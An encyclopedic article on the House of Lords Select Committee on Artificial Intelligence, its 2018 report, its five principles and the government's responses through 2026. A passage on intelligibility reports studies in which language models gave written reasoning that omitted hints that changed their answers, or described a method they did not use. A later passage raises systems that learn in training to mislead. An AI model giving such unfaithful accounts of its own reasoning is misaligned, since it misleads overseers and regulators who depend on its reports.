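# The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2017–2018) and its report "AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?"

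## The committee, its inquiry and what it meant by artificial intelligence

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary committee of the upper house of the UK Parliament. Its thirteen members, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, studied the economic, ethical and social implications of artificial intelligence (AI) from June 2017 to April 2018. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, on 16 April 2018. It proposed five principles for a voluntary code of conduct and advised against a general AI law for the time being. In December 2020 another Lords committee, the Liaison Committee, reviewed what ministers had done with the advice.

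### A temporary committee and its powers

A select committee is a group of members of one House of Parliament that takes evidence on a subject and reports on it. The Lords has permanent select committees on subjects such as the constitution and science and technology. It also sets up temporary ones on particular topics, usually four in each parliamentary session since 2012, according to the House of Lords' *New committee activity in 2023*. In 2017 peers called these "ad hoc committees". Hansard (2019), the official record of debates, shows that they had switched to "special inquiry committees" by March 2019.

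Members of the House propose topics, and the Liaison Committee, which oversees the other select committees, chooses among the proposals. For the 2017–18 session, 45 members submitted proposals, alone or jointly. Lord McFall, who chaired the Liaison Committee, set out its criteria in a debate on 3 April 2017 (Hansard, 2017). An inquiry should draw on the knowledge of members of the Lords, complement the work of House of Commons committees, cross departmental boundaries in government, and fit within one session. AI was one of the four topics chosen. On 27 June the House agreed that a committee on AI was desirable (Hansard, 2017), and two days later it appointed one.

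The committee's terms of reference, set by the motion of 29 June in Hansard (2017), were to study what advances in AI meant for the economy, for ethics and for society, and to report with recommendations by 31 March 2018. The motion gave members power to appoint specialist advisers, travel within the UK, publish their evidence and "send for persons, papers and records". That last power is weaker in practice than it sounds. In the April debate Lord Higgins complained that a Treasury minister had stopped officials from giving evidence to an earlier temporary committee on which he sat. He said the government then put many of that committee's ideas into a Budget without acknowledging them.

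A temporary select committee like this one can make recommendations, but it cannot bind the government. Ministers must reply in writing and the House debates the report, but by then the committee no longer exists. This one ceased to exist on the day it published its report, according to the House of Lords web page about it. Chairs of temporary committees thought this a serious flaw. In evidence of July 2018 for the House of Lords' *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* (2018), Lord Clement-Jones asked that the responsible minister appear before the reconvened committee once the government had replied, and that an update follow after a year.

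### The members and their interests

Lord Clement-Jones is a lawyer, a peer since 1998 and a former member of the Lords communications committee. When he became chair, he was already co-chairman of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of members of both Houses, so he knew the subject and many of the people in it. No party had a majority on the committee. The table gives each member's bench and the declared interests relevant to AI, taken from an appendix to the 2018 report. Crossbenchers belong to no party.

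| Member | Bench | Declared interests bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Clement-Jones (chair) | Liberal Democrat | Partner at the law firm DLA Piper; co-chair of the parliamentary group on AI; chair of the council of Queen Mary University of London |
| Baroness Grender | Liberal Democrat | None |
| Baroness Bakewell | Labour | None |
| Lord Giddens | Labour | None |
| Lord Hollick | Labour | Director of and shareholder in Honeywell International; adviser to and shareholder in We Predict, GP Bullhound and Brands Eye |
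| Lord Puttnam | Labour | Advisory board of Accenture (Ireland) |
| Lord Holmes of Richmond | Conservative | Speaking engagement at Apple; demonstrations of Microsoft products |
| Viscount Ridley | Conservative | Shares in an Octopus investment fund |
| Baroness Rock | Conservative | Director of Imagination Technologies until November 2017 and of Real World Technologies |
| Lord Swinfen | Conservative | Chairman of the Swinfen Charitable Trust |
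| Lord Levene of Portsoken | Crossbench | Chairman of General Dynamics UK, a defence company |
| Lord St John of Bletso | Crossbench | Director of Cognosec, a cybersecurity company |
| Bishop of Oxford | Bishop, no party | Treasurer of the parliamentary group on AI; a son who co-founded a group of games companies |

Five of the thirteen members held board or advisory posts in technology, defence or consulting companies, and none of the thirteen declared a trade union post. Two of the academics who gave oral evidence worked at Queen Mary, whose council the chairman led. None of this proves that an interest influenced a conclusion. Lord Levene's is the most pointed case, because he chaired an arms manufacturer while the committee took evidence on autonomous weapons. Yet the committee called the government's definition of such weapons out of step with other countries' and asked ministers to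 change it, which did little to favour the arms industry.

### The evidence

The members asked themselves and their witnesses five questions: how AI affects everyday life, what opportunities it offers the United Kingdom, what risks it carries, how to engage the public responsibly, and what ethical issues it raises. On 19 July 2017 they turned these into eleven more detailed questions in the House of Lords' *Call for evidence* (2017). These included when it is acceptable for nobody to be able to see how a system reaches its results ("black boxing"), and whether and how the government should regulate AI. Respondents had seven weeks, most of them in the summer holidays, to submit up to six sides of A4. Baroness Corston, who had chaired an earlier temporary committee, told the House of Lords review that summer deadlines are a huge problem for charities, and Lord Clement-Jones called the practice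 "absolutely ridiculous".

Even so, 223 written submissions arrived. Between October and December 2017 the members questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. They also went out to look:

- On 13 September eight members visited DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company in London. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman met them, and they saw a program that had taught itself the arcade game Breakout.
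- On 16 November six members went to Cambridge, to Microsoft's research laboratory, two start-ups (Prowler.io and Healx) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university group that studies the opportunities and risks of AI.
- On 20 November six members visited the BBC's Blue Room, a team that demonstrates new media technology.
- On 7 December five members met small companies, and several very large ones, at the trade association techUK.

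The company ASI Data Science gave the committee a lesson in programming a neural network, the kind of software behind most recent AI, and the National Cyber Security Centre gave the committee a private briefing. Dr Mateja Jamnik, a reader in AI at Cambridge, advised throughout. A second adviser, Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London, wrote a history of British government policy on AI. Her main case study was the Alvey Programme of the 1980s, a computing research scheme funded with £350 million of public and private money. It failed in its main aim of making British information technology firms more competitive, and nobody followed up its long-term results.

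Evidence from hearings and submissions is useful mostly for learning what informed people think and where they disagree. For example, many researchers blamed Hollywood and the press for the public's misunderstanding of AI. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* conceded part of the point, saying that twice as many people click on a headline if it mentions robots or AI. Sir David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, said researchers themselves were responsible for getting better stories told.

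The evidence the committee gathered was a poor basis for measuring the effects of AI. Several of the most striking figures in the 2018 report came from organisations describing their own products favourably. DeepMind's staff described a cut of up to 40% in the energy used to cool a Google data centre. Microsoft's researchers showed software that marked up a medical scan in 20 seconds, a job that normally takes a specialist between 90 minutes and two days. The founders of Prowler.io forecast that their model of taxi demand in Porto could make the whole system 40% more efficient. The committee's members did not test any of these claims and had no means to. The evidence on jobs was weaker still. In the Lords debate of November 2018, Lord Hollick said that predicted losses ranged from 10% to nearly 40% of the workforce, and that there was "as yet no substantive body of evidence to guide us" (Hansard,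 2018).

Some groups were also better represented among the witnesses than others. Seventeen of the 57 oral witnesses came from British universities, and nine from companies that make or use AI, including IBM, NVIDIA, Ocado and Thales. Google, Microsoft and DeepMind sent written evidence, as did the governments of Canada, China, Japan and South Korea. Among civil liberties groups, Privacy International and the Open Rights Group gave evidence in person, and Amnesty International, Liberty and Big Brother Watch did so in writing. The CBI, the employers' organisation, made a submission, but no trade union is named on the list, which is a significant gap in an inquiry that devoted much of a chapter to the labour market. Amazon, Apple and Facebook are also missing, although the committee said a good deal about large technology companies and their data.

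### The policy background

Government policy developed while the committee sat, and Lord Clement-Jones later told the House of Lords review that his committee had been "rather breathless" in keeping up. In March 2017 ministers had announced an independent review of how to grow the AI industry. Its leaders were Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of BenevolentAI. Both gave evidence to the Lords. Their report, known as the Hall-Pesenti Review, came out on 15 October 2017 with 18 recommendations on skills, the adoption of AI, access to data and research capacity. One was for "data trusts", which are standard, reusable agreements under which organisations could share data safely and to mutual benefit.

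The government responded on 27 November in its Industrial Strategy, a long-term plan for raising productivity. It made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" and announced three new bodies, plus a new role for an existing one. The 2018 report gives the fullest account of what ministers intended these four bodies to do.

**The AI Council** was to be an industry-led panel that would promote AI across the economy. Pesenti wanted a small membership from industry, universities and government, and an annual report on the country's progress against agreed measures.

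The Office for AI was to support the Council from inside government. Matt Hancock, then the digital minister, described it as a joint unit of the business and digital departments whose civil servants would manage policy and report to ministers.

**The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation** had the widest brief. It was to review existing rules, advise ministers on the ethical and safe use of data and AI, develop an ethical framework, and work with industry on data trusts. Hancock said it would not be a regulator, but his model for it was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which is a regulator, and the government planned to give it a basis in statute. The committee saw this tension and warned ministers against creating a regulator by accident. It added that the plans could serve as a blueprint for one if the country later needed it.

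The Alan Turing Institute, a data science centre founded in 2015, was also to become the national research centre for AI. Hancock wanted the ethics work done elsewhere so that the institute could accept industry sponsorship. Pesenti said his review had picked the institute because Turing's name was too famous to bypass. He also reported doubts in industry about how well it delivered. David Barber, a fellow there, said it could not easily take on more AI work with its existing funding.

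Before the announcements, Nicola Perrin of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, had complained to the committee of "a proliferation of different bodies" and asked it not to suggest another. The committee took her advice and divided its proposals among the four organisations, so many of the proposals depended on bodies that barely existed yet. The Centre would write the AI code and guidance on how intelligible AI systems must be. The Council would lead industry in telling people when AI makes decisions that affect them. The Institute would design conversion courses for graduates of other subjects. The Office for AI would draft a national policy framework, look for gaps in regulation and co-ordinate the other three organisations, with work programmes agreed every quarter.

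### What the committee meant by AI

Witnesses offered dozens of definitions of AI, and the members concluded that none was widely accepted. They used the government's definition from the Industrial Strategy, which covered any technology that can do "tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence" and gave seeing, recognising speech and translating as examples. They added only that present-day systems can usually learn from experience or adjust to what they encounter.

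Borrowing the definition meant that the committee and ministers would at least be arguing about the same thing. It also meant measuring AI against human intelligence, a standard nobody can fix precisely because people disagree about what human intelligence is and tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine does it. The word "usually" in the addition means that the expert systems of the 1980s still count as AI, even though they followed if-then rules that programmers had written in advance and learned almost nothing.

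Most of what the members saw was machine learning, in which a program improves with experience instead of following explicit instructions for each case. One way to do this is with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, and passes a signal on if the result crosses a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds until similar inputs give consistent outputs. Deep learning uses many such layers. In a network for recognising pictures, early layers detect edges, and later layers combine these into features and then into a whole object.

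Many computer scientists would have preferred the narrower term "machine learning". The members kept "artificial intelligence", partly because the public knows it, but mainly because machine learning is only the field's most successful branch and another might lead it one day. This fits their reading of the field's history, in which enthusiasm collapsed twice, in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and the late 1980s, and the methods that revived it were different from those that had failed.

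In the 2018 report, "AI" means narrow AI unless the text says otherwise, because the members saw general AI as remote. Narrow AI does specific tasks, and may do them better than any person, while general AI would match or exceed the whole range of human intellectual abilities. The committee's recommendations are therefore mainly about narrow AI. When the members write about legal liability or schools, they have in mind something like Microsoft's scan-reading software, which does one job and has its results checked by a doctor.

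The report has nine chapters and 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations. After the introduction, chapter 2 covers public understanding of AI. Chapter 3 covers the design of AI systems: who controls data, whether people can understand a system's decisions, and how prejudice gets into the system. Chapter 4 deals with investment, skills and visas for the companies that develop AI. Chapters 5 and 6 discuss AI's effects on work, education and inequality, and chapter 7 takes healthcare as a case study. Chapter 8 covers liability, crime and autonomous weapons. The last chapter contains the advice on regulation and the proposal for an AI code.

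## The five principles and the proposed AI code

The last chapter of the 2018 report proposes a single code of conduct, the "AI code", for any company or public body that develops or uses AI. The members offered five principles as a starting point:

1. People should develop AI "for the common good and benefit of humanity".
2. AI should operate "on principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over data, whether as individuals, families or communities.
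4. Every citizen has a right to an education that enables them to "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside AI.
5. Nobody should ever vest in AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

Many companies had already written their own principles. IBM had three, and Sage, which makes accounting software, had five. Kriti Sharma of Sage had taken her company's list to 1,500 AI developers in London, but she told the committee that the effort would fail if each firm worked alone. The committee agreed and wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to draw up a common code "with a degree of urgency", with help from the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute. The code would contain questions for organisations as a whole, checklists for the people who design and use AI systems, and concrete examples. Some sectors would get their own versions under similar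 branding. Signatories would have to consider setting up an ethics advisory board.

Organisations would sign the code voluntarily, but an outside body would check that they followed it. The committee suggested the Centre for this job too. The Centre would advise organisations that fell short and, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval. If the country later decided it needed a law, the code could become the basis for one.

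The five principles are a sentence each, too short to settle many disputes, so most of their meaning has to come from the earlier chapters. Those chapters contain the least support for the first principle. The most practical recommendation related to it is that research funders refuse money to AI projects unless the applicants explain how someone might misuse the work and how they will prevent it. UKRI, the national funding body, agreed and said its existing ethical review would cover this.

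### Intelligibility

Witnesses worried most about deep neural networks, because even the people who develop these systems often cannot tell which factors led to a result. Witnesses used the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability for what these systems lacked, sometimes interchangeably. The committee chose "intelligibility" as its broad term for how far people can understand an AI system and its decisions, and it distinguished two approaches to it. Technical transparency lets experts inspect how developers built a system, for example by reading its source code. Explainability is a system's ability to give the information and logic behind a decision in a form that people can understand.

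Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, distinguished between *ex ante* and *ex post* transparency. A system is transparent *ex ante* if someone can explain, before it is used, how it makes decisions. It is transparent *ex post* if nobody knows this in advance but investigators can discover it later by testing the system in the same circumstances. Reed thought society could sometimes do without the advance explanation if the benefits were large and anyone who lost out could get compensation. He wanted the law to require transparency where a system puts fundamental rights at risk.

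A refused loan shows how much these ideas differ. Suppose a bank trains a deep neural network on its past loans. A woman applies, and the network calculates a score of 0.46 from her income, debts, postcode and spending. The bank refuses her because her score is below 0.50.

Technical transparency would give a regulator the source code and the network's weights, perhaps millions of numbers. The regulator could reproduce the applicant's score of 0.46 exactly and still be unable to give her a reason for it. Before launch, the bank could have told applicants what information the network would use and where the cut-off lay, but not how the network would weigh a short credit history against a good salary, since nobody wrote that rule. After the decision, the bank can run her application again with one thing changed, and may find that another £3,000 of income raises the score to 0.51. This is a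 counterfactual explanation, and she can act on it. But a different postcode might have done the same, and if postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, the bank has an obvious motive to mention only the income.

The committee accepted that full technical transparency is difficult or impossible for some AI systems and often useless to the public, but it wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if these were less accurate. It declared it unacceptable to deploy any system that could have a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". It admitted that this might delay the deployment of deep neural networks.

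"Will take" requires an explanation before the decision, which the bank cannot supply. Applied strictly, the rule would have kept the network out of lending. Several witnesses had argued against going so far, some because people's decisions are often impenetrable too. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh suggested licensing critical systems on their results in standard tests, regardless of how they worked internally. That rule suits software that reads medical scans better than it suits lending, because doctors eventually learn who was ill, while nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

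Ministers sided with the objectors, warning in the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI and so deny patients part of their care. The health department expected many diagnostic tools to rely on deep learning and worried about programmes already under way. It preferred counterfactuals and accounts of how much weight an algorithm gives to each input.

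Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, pointed out that the safeguards in the Data Protection Bill then before Parliament applied only to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". He told the committee that organisations seldom leave highly significant decisions entirely to a machine. More often the software advises a person, for example in detecting child abuse. If a loan officer looks at the 0.46 and clicks "refuse", the safeguards may not apply, even though the score determined the outcome. Veale preferred a 2016 French law that covers public bodies' decisions taken "on the basis of" algorithmic processing. The committee shared his concern. Its own demand for an explanation also covers advisory systems, because it depends on the decision's impact on the person.

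UK law has since moved towards Veale on this point and away from the committee on the main one. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A bank therefore can no longer avoid the rules by having a loan officer merely click through. According to Chambers and Partners, in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the human must have the authority to change the outcome and be able to use it before the decision takes effect. The gap Veale identified is narrower but remains, because the bank still falls outside the rules if an officer genuinely considers the case, even if the score counted for a great deal.

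If a significant decision is solely automated, the bank must give the woman information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The bank does not have to wait until someone can explain the network before using it. The Act keeps its tighter limits mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026).

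The word "explanation" does not appear among those safeguards, so much depends on what the ICO counts as information. Under its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (March 2026), a general privacy notice is not enough, and people must receive information specific to their own decision, as Leiu (2026) points out in *Automated decision-making*. EU law requires more. In a 2025 case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and the results, but that court's new rulings do not bind British courts.

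Language models have added a difficulty that the committee did not foresee. They can generate fluent explanations of almost anything they do, so a model could appear to meet the committee's test with a false explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps by which another Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked for its method, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

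These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the percentages may not hold for models from late 2026. Still, a regulator would be unwise to accept a system's account of itself without testing it against the system's behaviour, as in Reed's *ex post* transparency.

The committee had asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to write guidance on intelligibility. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute instead published draft guidance on explaining AI decisions in December 2019.

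### Fairness, data rights and education

The second principle's call for fairness is mainly about software that learns prejudice from data. If a company's interviewers used to turn women away, a program trained on its past hiring will probably learn to do the same. Even accurate data has this effect if it records an unfair society. Such bias can be hard to fix. Google's photo software had failed to distinguish black people from gorillas, and nearly three years later the company had only disabled searches for gorillas. Ansgar Koene, a witness, distinguished bias that a task requires, such as giving frail patients priority, from unnecessary bias, which people tend to miss unless they look for it. The committee wanted a government fund to pay for tools that audit training data, with applications by spring 2019. In their reply, ministers acknowledged the problem of bias but did not mention the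 fund.

In discussing data rights, the committee repeatedly cited a deal between DeepMind and the Royal Free London, an NHS hospital trust. The trust gave DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app for detecting acute kidney injury. The ICO ruled in 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law. Streams did not use AI, as both the committee and the ministers pointed out, but the case mattered because other hospitals were making similar deals. Each trust negotiated alone, sometimes against companies with far more experienced negotiators, and nobody was sure what the data was worth. The Royal Free got five years' free use of the app. The committee asked for a national framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018, and wanted the ICO to have powers to review large data agreements before public bodies signed them.

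A single patient's record is worth very little until it is combined with others and prepared for training an algorithm, which may be why the third principle protects families and communities as well as individuals. This also explains the committee's objection to data trusts, the reusable sharing agreements that the Hall-Pesenti Review had proposed. As planned, these gave no say to the people whose records the organisations would share. The committee suggested regular consultation or personal data representatives, and ministers promised only to consider how to include them. In 2019 the Open Data Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the Office for AI tested data trusts in three pilots, on illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services in Greenwich.

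The fourth principle is odd for a company to sign, because a right to education is a claim on the state. It draws on the report's chapters on work and schools. Miles Berry, who helped design England's 2014 computing curriculum, told the committee that his draft had included the social risks and opportunities of technology. The final version left out much of this, and the committee wanted it restored. It also warned against cutting the arts and humanities to make room for computing. Andrew Orlowski of the technology news site *The Register* said that his children had lessons on algorithms every week and on history once or twice a term.

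### The power to hurt, destroy or deceive

The fifth principle is an outright ban, and its effect on weapons depends on the meaning of "autonomous". The Ministry of Defence reserved the word for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and called a machine that follows predefined rules "automated". Other governments defined "autonomous" much more broadly. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself.

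The Israeli Harpy drone shows how the American and British definitions differ. It can circle over an area and decide which target to attack, and Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales considered it autonomous. The American definition seems to cover it, but the British one does not, because it requires a system to understand its commander's intentions. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, thought the Harpy was a fairly simple machine that the arms industry had oversold, but he also called the British standard so high as to be meaningless. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, came closer to defending that standard, saying that a weapon with orders to look for certain features is following a predictable program.

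The ministry's definition mattered because ministers had promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 argued that such a promise could sound progressive without constraining anything. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) describes the British criteria as so far in the technological future that they might never apply. The fifth principle has the same weakness if signatories use the ministry's definition, because it would not prohibit any existing weapon.

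The committee asked ministers to convene a panel of military and AI experts and bring the definition into line with other countries' within eight months. Matt Hancock had told members that no internationally agreed definition existed and that humanitarian law was sufficient. In June 2018 the ministry replied that it had no plans to change its wording while talks at the United Nations continued, although the committee had complained that the British wording was an obstacle to agreement in those talks. Lord Browne called the reply "beyond disappointment" in the November debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018).

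Five years later another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, considered how to define autonomous weapons. By then the complaint was that Britain had no operational definition at all, as the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) records. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) called the committee's conclusions "hardly radical" and its members part of the political and security establishment. The committee had no more success than its predecessor, and in April 2024 Computer Weekly reported that the government still maintained that humanitarian law made both a definition and a new treaty unnecessary.

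The report gives less attention to deception. Its pages on misuse are about people who exploit AI, for example to automate emails tailored to trick one recipient, and the fifth principle concerns a power that somebody "vests" in a machine. That wording would not cover a system that learned to mislead people in training without anybody intending it, so the company that built it could sign the code and comply with the fifth principle as written.

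### Whether a voluntary code could work

Mike Lynch, a software entrepreneur, told the committee that voluntary measures could not work for AI and that only law would. He argued that, without agreement or precedent about what is acceptable, people would interpret the same questions differently. Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia inadvertently illustrated the problem with voluntary measures. When members asked how Nvidia made sure that its staff knew and followed its ethical principles, he struggled to answer and said that "as a technologist it is not my core thinking".

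Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist, thought the market would encourage ethical conduct because companies that had ethics boards, reviewed their policies and were open about it would attract customers and partners more easily than others. The committee largely agreed, but worried that ethical principles could become "a meaningless box-ticking exercise".

Burbidge's argument is most convincing when the buyer is also the person at risk. In the loan example, the bank chooses the network, and the woman it refuses has no say. Losing a seal of approval would hurt the bank only if its customers noticed and cared, and the committee had reason to doubt that they would. It had described AdChoices, the advertising industry's voluntary scheme for informing people about targeted adverts, as "largely ineffective". Lynch's argument also has a gap, because a code is one way to create the agreement he found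 missing, and the proposed checklists and examples might have supplied some of it.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation never wrote the code. In June 2018 ministers neither accepted nor rejected the proposal, replying that the Centre would choose its projects after a public consultation. In December 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee called for a move from stating ethical principles to applying them.

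In 2026, the closest equivalent to the AI code is a narrower code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to produce it, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). By contrast, the Centre never had a legal duty to write the AI code. The ICO's code will be non-binding guidance on data protection, according to a letter from the minister Ian Murray to a Commons committee, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). It can therefore cover the third principle and parts of the second, but very little of the rest.

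Later lists of principles had more official backing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles in May 2019. The British government published another five in a March 2023 white paper, for sector regulators to apply. The table compares both lists with the committee's.

| Theme | Lords committee, 2018 | OECD, 2019 | UK government, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good | First principle | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No separate principle |
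| Understanding AI | Intelligibility | Transparency and explainability | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
| Fairness | With intelligibility | Under human-centred values | Separate principle |
| Privacy and data rights | Third principle | Under human-centred values | No separate principle |
| Education | Fourth principle | In separate advice to governments | No separate principle |
| Harm | Ban on autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive | Robustness, security and safety | Safety, security and robustness |
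| Responsibility | No principle | Accountability | Accountability and governance |
| Challenging a decision | No principle | Under transparency | Contestability and redress |

The largest gap in the committee's list is accountability. The five principles describe what a bank's network should be like, but they don't settle who must answer for a wrong refusal or how the applicant could challenge it. The committee treated legal liability separately and wanted the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to look into it. The two later lists fill the gap. They also replace the ban on harmful powers with a general requirement of safety, which is easier for a regulator to apply because it allows degrees. Neither of them has a principle about weapons.

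## What the government did with the recommendations, and the 2020 follow-up report

Ministers replied on 27 June 2018, ten weeks after the committee reported. In a warm covering letter, Gyimah and James (2018), the ministers for science and for digital industries, wrote that they were "reassured" that the committee's findings matched the government's own work and ambitions. The findings did largely match, so it is hard to tell what the committee changed.

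### The 2018 reply and the Lords debate

Ministers agreed most readily with recommendations that matched what they were already doing or required little of them. They accepted the advice against a general AI law. They had already announced a review of whether other regulated markets could copy Open Banking, which lets customers pass their bank data to other firms. The Competition and Markets Authority was building a team of data scientists and economists to study how algorithms affect markets. Ministers also pointed to the AI Sector Deal, a package of up to £950 million from government, industry and universities that they had launched in April. It is unclear how much of this money was new, because the government's reply put the figure at up to £525 million in one paragraph and up to £603 million in another.

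The government rejected few recommendations outright. The committee had wanted the British Business Bank to reserve part of a £2.5 billion investment fund for AI companies that needed money to grow. Ministers answered that the fund was "sector agnostic" and could not favour any technology. The Ministry of Defence declined to change its definition of an autonomous system. Computing lessons also stayed the same, because the education secretary had promised not to change the national curriculum further during that parliament. Ministers pointed out that the computer science GCSE already covered some ethics.

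More often, ministers did not address what the committee had asked. When it wanted to know who in the Cabinet was responsible for AI policy, they replied with three paragraphs on the Alan Turing Institute's partnerships, funding and staff. When it wanted a global summit, they listed the new AI bodies and the Sector Deal again. They also admitted that they had answered nine recommendations only in part or not at all, because these concerned the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose role they were about to consult on. The nine included the AI code, the guidance on intelligible AI and the search for gaps in regulation, so much of what was original in the 2018 report got no real answer.

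When the Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, Lord Clement-Jones called the government's reply "a mixed scorecard" (Hansard). He credited ministers with appointing a chair for the Centre, which was starting studies of algorithmic bias and microtargeting, and with committing to a national retraining scheme. But he thought the Sector Deal was only a start towards a national policy, and found the education department defensive about apprenticeships and skills shortages. Lord Stevenson, speaking for Labour, could not work out from the reply how the new bodies fitted together. He said ministers broadly accepted the committee's principles but had done very little to put them into practice. The minister, Lord Henley, gave the government "five or six out of 10", or perhaps a little more.

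The committee could do little about Google's absorption of DeepMind's healthcare business, which happened days before the debate and included the Streams app at the centre of the Royal Free affair. Lord Hollick told the House that members had heard on their visit to DeepMind that Google had promised to leave the business inside DeepMind and in London. He and two other committee members asked what the government thought of this. In his reply, Lord Henley mentioned DeepMind only once, as one of the big names that had made their home in Britain.

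### A second look in 2020

The committee no longer existed, so it could not press any of these points. Lord Clement-Jones had asked that summer for a way to call ministers back. The Lords later adopted a procedure that lets the Liaison Committee take evidence on what happened to a temporary committee's recommendations and publish a report. AI was the first subject to go through this procedure, according to Wired-Gov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence*.

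The follow-up began with a letter of questions from Lord McFall on 30 January 2020. The science minister, Amanda Solloway (2020), replied on 14 August, late because of the pandemic. Her letter is the most useful document on what the government did, because it mostly reports what had come of particular promises Lord McFall had asked about. The AI Council, which ministers had announced in November 2017, had met formally once, in September 2019, and its working groups had stopped in March 2020 so that members could help with the pandemic. Solloway said it was "too early" to assess the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Lawyers on the Open Data Institute's project had concluded that trust law was the wrong legal structure for data trusts, and suggested companies or contracts instead.

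The Liaison Committee held an evidence session that autumn and published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* on 18 December. In UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report*, Lord Clement-Jones praised the government for setting up a range of advisory bodies, but said that there had to be more and better coordination and that it "must start at the top". The danger was that ministers would become complacent and treat setting up institutions as the achievement. The tone of their letters gave some support to this concern. Solloway had closed hers with "We hope you are reassured by this response", and she and the digital minister, Caroline Dinenage, used the same sentence in February 2021 to close their covering letter to the government's reply.

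That reply, the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), takes the recommendations in groups.

The Liaison Committee argued that the pandemic had made people depend more on technology, and that they could no longer be left to learn passively how AI used their data. It said the government had to explain this to them, starting with its own uses. Ministers agreed that trust mattered and pointed to their National Data Strategy, which left at least some of the work to the public by aiming to make them "responsible data citizens".

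The Liaison Committee thought that people had agreed on enough ethical principles and now needed to apply them. It wanted the Centre to publish national standards in two parts, one for those who develop AI and one for the policymakers and businesses that use it. Ministers did not commit to any standards. More than three years after announcing the Centre, they were still considering what its functions should be.

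The Liaison Committee found that nobody had a clear idea of how AI would affect employment, but warned that complacency could leave people "underequipped" for the work that remained. It asked the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk, and called for a training scheme to help people work alongside AI. In response, ministers cited an official estimate that about 7.5% of jobs were at high risk of automation. They also cited a World Economic Forum forecast that automation would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 and create 133 million. The forecast predated the pandemic and had less than two years left to run, so it was poor grounds for optimism. Ministers also listed new AI apprenticeships and general adult skills programmes, including £8 million for digital boot camps.

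The Liaison Committee's main recommendation was for a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy and the use of data in national and local government. This committee would first commission a five-year AI strategy and decide whether the existing bodies were enough. Ministers replied that two departments shared responsibility for AI policy, while the Cabinet Office was responsible for the government's own use of AI. They said they were considering the AI Council's proposal for a national strategy, which might cover Cabinet committees. The law firm Slaughter and May reported the response under the headline *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy*. The Liaison Committee also wanted "immediate steps" to appoint a Chief Data Officer, who would promote AI and the safe use of public data across the public service. Ministers instead named three people to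 run the Government Digital Service and a new Central Digital and Data Office, none with the title of Chief Data Officer.

The House debated the 2020 report on 25 May 2022, seventeen months after publication, and the follow-up closed that day, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* page. By then ministers had published a National AI Strategy (September 2021) that covered ten years instead of five. They had also created a Cabinet committee for science and technology in general, but not one for AI.

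### Six recommendations followed to 2026

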